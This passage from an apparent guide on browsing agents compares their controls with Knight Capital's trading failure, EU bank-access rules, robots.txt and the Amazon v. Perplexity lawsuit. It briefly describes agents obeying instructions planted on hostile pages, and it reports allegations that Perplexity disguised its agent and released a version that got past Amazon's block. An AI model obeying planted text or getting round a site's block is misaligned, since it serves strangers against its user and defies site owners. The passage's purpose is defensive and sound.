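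- **Alerts that someone would read.** From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
- **A rule for disconnecting.** Staff looked for the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg as well.

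Knight released its software in stages, as developers of browsing agents are often told to do. This did little good because nobody checked the result of each stage, and Knight had no firm-wide limit that could stop the orders. Leftover code is also a risk for agents. If a team removes a tool from the agent's instructions but leaves it connected, a later change may bring it back into use. When something goes wrong, the team should disconnect the agent before looking for the cause.

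The market access rule already applied to Knight and required most of the controls it lacked. Knight's reviews had mainly listed the controls it already had. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market, and it fixed the problem without considering whether similar errors could occur in other systems. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate, which, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

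More than a year after the failure, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, a small sum compared with the loss. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The binding rule gave the SEC a clear basis for punishing Knight but did not ensure that Knight installed the checks.

### EU rules for access to bank accounts

Some companies act on their customers' bank accounts. For example, a budgeting app may collect balances from several banks, and a payment service may start a transfer from a shopper's account to an online shop.

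Many of these companies used to ask for the customer's online banking password and log in as the customer, a practice called screen scraping. The bank couldn't easily distinguish the company from the customer. The company could see everything the customer could, including accounts it had no reason to look at, and the customer had to change the password to revoke access. A browsing agent in a logged-in browser has much the same access today.

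The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) replaced this with a more controlled arrangement. With a budgeting app, it works as follows:

1. The app's company identifies itself to the bank.
2. The bank asks the customer to prove who they are in at least two ways, using something they know, something they have or something they are. A password and a code on their phone would do. EU law calls this strong customer authentication.
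3. The bank gives the app information on the accounts the customer has designated, and not on the others.
4. The app can keep reading balances and the last 90 days of transactions. Once 180 days have passed since the last full check, the bank has to carry out another.

Payments have a stricter check. The customer sees the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. A rule like this would have caught the ticket whose price rose while a browsing agent was deciding whether to buy it.

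Online banking sessions also end after at most five minutes without activity, whereas someone may stay logged in to a shop or a mailbox for weeks.

Regulators allow some payments without the full check, evidently to avoid asking customers for it too often. One exemption covers remote payments of up to €30, as long as those made since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Another covers payments that the company's own analysis rates as low risk, but only while its fraud rate for that type of payment stays at or below a published reference rate. If its fraud rate is too high for two quarters in a row, the company must stop using the exemption until the rate has been low enough for a quarter.

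Tying automatic approval to a measured failure rate is worth copying, but it would be harder to apply to browsing agents. Customers tend to notice and report missing money, while a misdirected email or a false form entry may go unnoticed.

### What regulators changed about password logins

The 2018 rules did not ban outside companies from using a customer's login details. A bank can build a dedicated interface for these companies or let them use the same login page as its customers, but either way the company must be able to identify itself. A bank that prevents a company from using those details may be breaking the rules by creating an obstacle.

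If a bank's dedicated interface fails, an outside company can generally use the customer's login page until the bank restores it. The rules presume a failure when five requests in a row have gone unanswered for 30 seconds. The company must still identify itself, tell the bank, take only the data that the customer's request requires, log what it reads, and justify the access to its regulator if asked. These conditions fairly clearly reflect regulators' concerns about ordinary screen scraping, which gave a bank no reliable way of knowing who was in the account and put no technical limit on what that company read.

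The replacement has not worked especially well. Ifrim (2026), in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, interviewed Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird, who said that banks' interfaces were sometimes unreliable, the data incomplete and the authentication cumbersome. Regulators also found the ban on obstacles hard to enforce. McInnes blamed incentives as well, because banks had to build the interfaces largely for potential competitors and couldn't charge them for access.

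Banks did the minimum when the law required them to provide an interface, and a small shop with no legal duty has even less reason to make the effort. Websites may therefore not build safe interfaces for browsing agents or publish the sitemaps that ceLLMate needs.

### New payment rules, due from late 2028

The EU is replacing the law behind these arrangements with a Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive (PSD3). The Commission proposed the package in June 2023, and the final agreed texts appeared in April 2026. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected formal adoption by early summer, but the Council, which represents the member states, didn't adopt its position until 29 October, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

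As of early December 2026, the European Parliament had not yet held its final vote on the Payment Services Regulation (PSR). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date, after the economic affairs committee backed the regulation by 45 votes to two. Parliament could still change or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the changes to account access will start between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, companies work under the 2018 rules.

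The new regulation keeps the basic arrangement but will require banks to offer a dashboard where customers can see which companies have access to their accounts and withdraw that access. It also specifies which obstacles to access are illegal and gives national regulators stronger powers to act against them. A similar dashboard would be useful for browsing agents, because a person who has let an agent log in to several sites currently has no single place to end that access.

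### How the two fields compare with browsing agents

| | Trading algorithms | Companies acting on bank accounts in the EU | Browsing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate test environment** | Required in the EU | Banks must offer a test facility, with no sensitive information in it | Advised. Google built a synthetic web, and small teams can use saved pages |
| **Limited first deployment** | EU firms must set limits on investments, orders, positions and exchanges | Access covers only the accounts the customer has designated, from the first day | Developers choose. Anthropic began with 1,000 users |
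| **Identification** | EU firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader or client | The company identifies itself to the bank | An agent in the user's browser usually looks like the user. ChatGPT agent signs its requests |
| **Stop control** | EU firms must be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once | Banks must authenticate the customer again after 180 days. The dashboard for withdrawing access is due from late 2028 | At the end of 2025, 20 of 30 widely used agents had a documented way to pause or stop them |
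| **Outside supervision** | Regulators can inspect and fine firms, which authorise their own releases | Regulators can demand audit reports and access logs | Mostly voluntary, through invited testers and independent researchers |

Browsing agents fall furthest behind on identification and outside supervision. A single developer can build a test environment or set a spending limit, but can't appoint a regulator or make websites recognise an agent's signature.

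Applying the trading rules to a browsing agent would still not make it as predictable as a trading program, because the two receive very different information. A conventional trading program reads prices, volumes and order confirmations in fixed formats. Dishonest traders try to mislead it, for example by placing orders they intend to cancel, and EU firms have to watch for such manipulation. But misleading orders can't give the program a new task. A browsing agent reads free text written by strangers and may treat any sentence as an instruction.

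Test results are less reliable for web agents than for trading algorithms. Every year, an EU trading firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, but testers can't double the difficulty of a web page in the same way.

Limits are also harder to set for web agents. A program can check an order's price and size, or a payment's amount and payee, against preset values. A developer can cap how many emails an agent sends but can't use a number to check whether an email is the one the user wanted, and a single message can give away a password-reset code.

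Even a well-designed approval step can fail when the person approving is deceived. The new payment regulation will entitle consumers to a refund if a fraudster posing as their bank or payment company persuades them to pay. Customers can approve such a theft even when the amount and payee on the screen match the payment. A browsing agent misled by a hostile page can lead its user to make the same mistake.

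Trading algorithms and web agents are becoming more alike, because some trading firms now use generative AI to produce signals that ordinary trading software acts on, often with no person involved. ESMA advises these firms to consider the risks of such signals when they design the checks on their orders. Developers of web agents can design similar checks for purchases, since ordinary code can check the price and the seller regardless of what the model has read, but there is much less to check in an email or enquiry form.

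## What websites and the law expect of software visiting for a user

A bank in the EU has to give an identified payment company access to a customer's account, but an online shop has no such duty towards a browsing agent, and its owner may not want the agent there. To keep agents out or set conditions for them, owners can use robots.txt (an old convention for automated visitors), their own terms of service, and laws written long before browsing agents existed.

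### robots.txt

In 1994 the programmer Martijn Koster proposed that each website keep a small text file, robots.txt, listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, made the convention a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A shop's file might contain two lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
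```

The asterisk means that the rules apply to every crawler. A crawler is a program that goes through websites and collects their pages, for example for a search engine. In the second line, the owner asks crawlers to stay out of the checkout. The owner can also name one crawler and give it different rules.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler reads a site's robots.txt file before it visits other pages, finds the rules addressed to it, and follows the most specific one that matches the address it wants. If the site has no robots.txt, the crawler may visit everything. If the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits. It shouldn't normally use a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours.

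Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. RFC 9309 states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a program that ignores them can still fetch the pages unless the owner blocks it some other way. The file is also public, so an owner who lists a secret page in it gives away the address. The standard doesn't limit how fast a program may request pages. Some owners add a "Crawl-delay" line for this, but many crawlers ignore it.

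### Whether robots.txt applies to one person's agent

An agent that opens a page at a user's request is automated, but it isn't collecting pages across the web. *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (Kozak, 2024) suggests clarifying what counts as a "crawler" in RFC 9309 or writing separate rules for agents.

The disagreement became a public quarrel in August 2025, when Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past sites that had refused them. Perplexity answered that its assistants are not crawlers. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes its argument that user-driven agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt but thought it was justified, because a site that would show a page to a person should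 also show it to software working for that person.

This is a good argument when the software visits a single page. A secretary who looks up train times for an employer doesn't need the railway's permission, and most people would object if a site barred a blind visitor from using a screen reader.

The comparison gets weaker as the number of pages grows. A person comparing kettles might open eight pages and see the adverts on each. An agent might open 60 and show its user none of the adverts, so the shop pays to serve more pages and earns less from them. Perplexity has more or less accepted the point about adverts. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes the company's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon.

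A tool that works on request can also obey robots.txt. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes running the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's page fetcher read the file and stopped where the rules disallowed access. When Cloudflare removed the rule and showed a block page instead, ChatGPT stopped again. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so it benefits when site owners worry about bots, but the test is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

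It can be unclear whether a general rule for all crawlers applies to an agent visiting for a user, because the site's owner may have written it years ago with search engines in mind. The owner's position is clear when a rule names the agent or a page blocks it. A prototype's developer has little reason to argue over the unclear cases, since they chose the sites and can pick others.

### The W3C's duties for browsers

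Besides considering site owners' wishes, a browser has obligations to its user. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, calls browsers "user agents". The W3C's design principles for the web platform, as quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, tell designers to "always put user needs above all" when making trade-offs. The W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025) list four duties that a browser owes its user: protection, discretion, honesty and loyalty.

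Protection means actively guarding the user's data, beyond basic security. Several browsing agents did this badly. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that these agents could read across the boundary that ordinary browsers enforce between sites.

Discretion means taking care over where the user's information goes. This is harder for a browsing agent because it usually has to send page contents to the company running the model. Two Californians sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026, accusing it of going further. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports their allegation that the Comet browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history, even when they weren't using the assistant. No court has ruled on this, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November. If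 the allegation is true, the tracking was a plain breach of the duty of discretion.

Honesty means giving the user the information they need to make their own decisions. An agent has more to disclose than a browser does, because it reads pages that the user hasn't seen. An agent that buys a substitute product without telling the user fails this duty, even if the substitute is better.

Loyalty requires the browser to put the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including its maker's. Educated Guesswork, written by a former Mozilla employee, points out that an agent can ignore sponsored products and rank the rest by what the user wants, while an ordinary browser displays them in the order the shop chose. But an agent that follows planted instructions serves whoever planted them, and a company that took a commission from shops would have a motive to steer its agent towards those shops.

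Browsing agents could serve users better than ordinary browsers do, but for now they protect users less well. The duties the W3C describes don't settle what an agent owes an online shop, which was the issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

Amazon's lawyer gave Amazon's version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025. According to the letter, the trouble began in November 2024, when Perplexity ordered goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

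In August 2025 Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser working inside customers' accounts. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports from the complaint that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

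Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025. Amazon's terms of service let agents use only the public parts of its site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). But the lawsuit relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian statute. A company suing under the CFAA must show, among other things, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon counted the cost of tracking and blocking Comet as a loss.

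Comet's posing as Chrome was probably less serious than it sounds. Every browser sends sites a short description of itself, the User-Agent string, and browser makers have long padded theirs with names from other browsers because many sites treat unfamiliar browsers badly. Chrome's string contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, and Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string. The version of Comet that Perplexity released after Amazon's block is harder to excuse, because by then Perplexity knew what Amazon wanted.

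### The rulings up to December 2026

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found that the agent probably lacked authorisation, because Amazon had refused permission and the customers' consent was not a substitute. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order eight days later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

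The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a customer asks Comet to shop, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, which the browser carries out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that the customer accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

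The judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals, since the CFAA carries criminal as well as civil liability. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges distinguished the case from Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, whose own systems had sent messages on Facebook.

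In court, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's machine, and Amazon would presumably object just as much. Against Perplexity, the post notes that a company can update its browser remotely and could send it commands that no customer asked for, so traffic from a customer's computer doesn't prove that the customer is in charge. The court's test is easy to apply, but a developer can satisfy it by rerouting traffic without giving the user any more control.

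The judges kept their ruling narrow, writing that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims based on contracts or on harm to others. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

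In the latest ruling, at the start of December, Judge Chesney dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let the company continue with claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet decided the whole case, and facts that emerge at a trial could still affect the outcome.

### Using a customer's own login

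For now, a company whose agent works inside the customer's own browser has a reasonable defence against hacking claims in the western states where the Ninth Circuit's ruling applies. Courts elsewhere in the US don't have to follow it.

The defence is weaker for an agent that runs in a remote browser, because the company's machines then contact the shop directly. Cooley warns that such agents carry more legal risk. However, developers who avoid remote browsers for this reason give up the design that is safer for the user's computer and files.

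It is also unclear who "accesses" a site when an agent does something the user never requested. The ruling concerned an assistant carrying out its user's instructions. If planted text sends the agent into the user's order history, neither the user nor the developer chose to go there.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. Suing customers would be unpopular, and blocking the agent is easier. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, in September 2026. Constantin quotes the message Muse's users received, according to which continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

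Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords, because the agent uses them from secure storage without reading them. Both statements could be true, since a system can store a password without showing it to the model. Meta had also refused Amazon's request to remove the Amazon store from Muse.

If an agent logs in to a shop against the shop's terms, the shop may block the session halfway through an order, or perhaps close the user's account. Developers should warn users of this risk before asking for their login details.

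### Responsibility for an agent's purchases and mistakes

Product terms usually make the user responsible for the agent's actions, as Anthropic's guide to its Chrome extension does. Such terms divide responsibility between the company and its customer, but they don't bind a shop or a stranger who receives a false message, because neither has agreed to them.

US contract law also mostly holds the user responsible. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool and hold the person who uses it responsible for the results. So if an agent orders ten kettles from a shop's automatic checkout, the user can't escape the contract just because software placed the order.

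Section 10 lets a person cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly tell the other side, return the goods or follow reasonable instructions about them, and not have benefited from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms.

The section fits browsing agents poorly. It covers an error "made by the individual", and a court might decide that the agent's misreading of a page was not the individual's error. Most shops also show a summary before the final click, which counts as a chance to correct the order even if only the agent saw it. For the user with ten kettles, the shop's returns policy is probably more useful. A developer can help more by having the agent show the user the order summary and wait for approval.

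Users may have claims against the agent's developer under consumer protection law. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promised its agent would always ask before paying, then sold one that often didn't, would be an obvious target. In 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies over safety incidents. A consumer protection case would more naturally cover misled customers than a shop or police department that an agent had bothered.

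Those outsiders can only bring an ordinary claim for harm, and the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid such a claim. They first have to find out whose agent caused the harm, which is difficult when the agent looks like any other visitor.

### Signed requests

A User-Agent string can't solve that problem, because any program can send any string it likes. A newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures, which outsiders can check but can't forge:

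1. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret, and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and states where the directory is.
3. The site fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature.
4. The site's owner decides whether to admit, slow down or refuse that developer's agents.

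A signed request includes an expiry time and the site's name, so anyone who copies it cannot reuse it for long or on another site. Cloudflare keeps a public list of bots, with a field for the address of each bot's key directory.

A valid signature proves whose agent sent a request, but not that the user wanted it, because an agent following a planted instruction still signs its requests. Signing is easier for agents in remote browsers, where the private key can stay on the company's servers. A key inside a browser extension would be on every user's computer, where someone could copy it. But agents in remote browsers have a weaker defence under the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

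Only some agents identify themselves to websites. ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare cites it as an example of good practice. But TollBit (2025), a company that sells services to publishers, found that agents running in rented cloud browsers typically look like ordinary visitors using Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. Amazon's complaint about Muse suggests that this was still common in September 2026.

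Some agents don't identify themselves, partly because identification makes them easier to block. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* interprets Amazon's 2025 letter as leaving room for agents that identify themselves, but the letter also demands that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decides about agents. Websites that want agents to identify themselves will probably have to admit some that do.

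### Decisions about other people's sites before release

A developer can settle most of these questions in an afternoon for a prototype that visits four shops.

The agent should identify itself. If a shop's pages break for unfamiliar browsers, the developer can keep the usual Chromium user-agent string and add the agent's name and a link to a contact page at the end. A remote browser can also sign its requests.

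The program should limit how fast the agent loads pages for all users combined, because 500 people comparing kettles at once look like an attack to a small shop. One page every few seconds per site is a cautious start. If the server replies "Too Many Requests", the program should wait as long as the reply specifies. Saving each page for an hour or so avoids fetching the same price repeatedly.

The program should keep refusing form submissions, apart from searches the developer has checked, unless the site's owner has agreed to them.

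The developer should read each shop's terms and robots.txt, note the date, and drop any shop that refuses agents. Under the terms at issue in the Perplexity case, an agent that identifies itself and stays on Amazon's public pages would be acceptable, but one that logs in would not. If a shop blocks the agent after release, the developer should stop and write to the owner. Releasing a version that gets past the block, as Amazon says Perplexity did, gives the owner evidence for a lawsuit.

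The contact page needs an address that a person reads every day. That person should be able to switch the agent off for one site without asking anyone, and should have ready access to the log of submissions.
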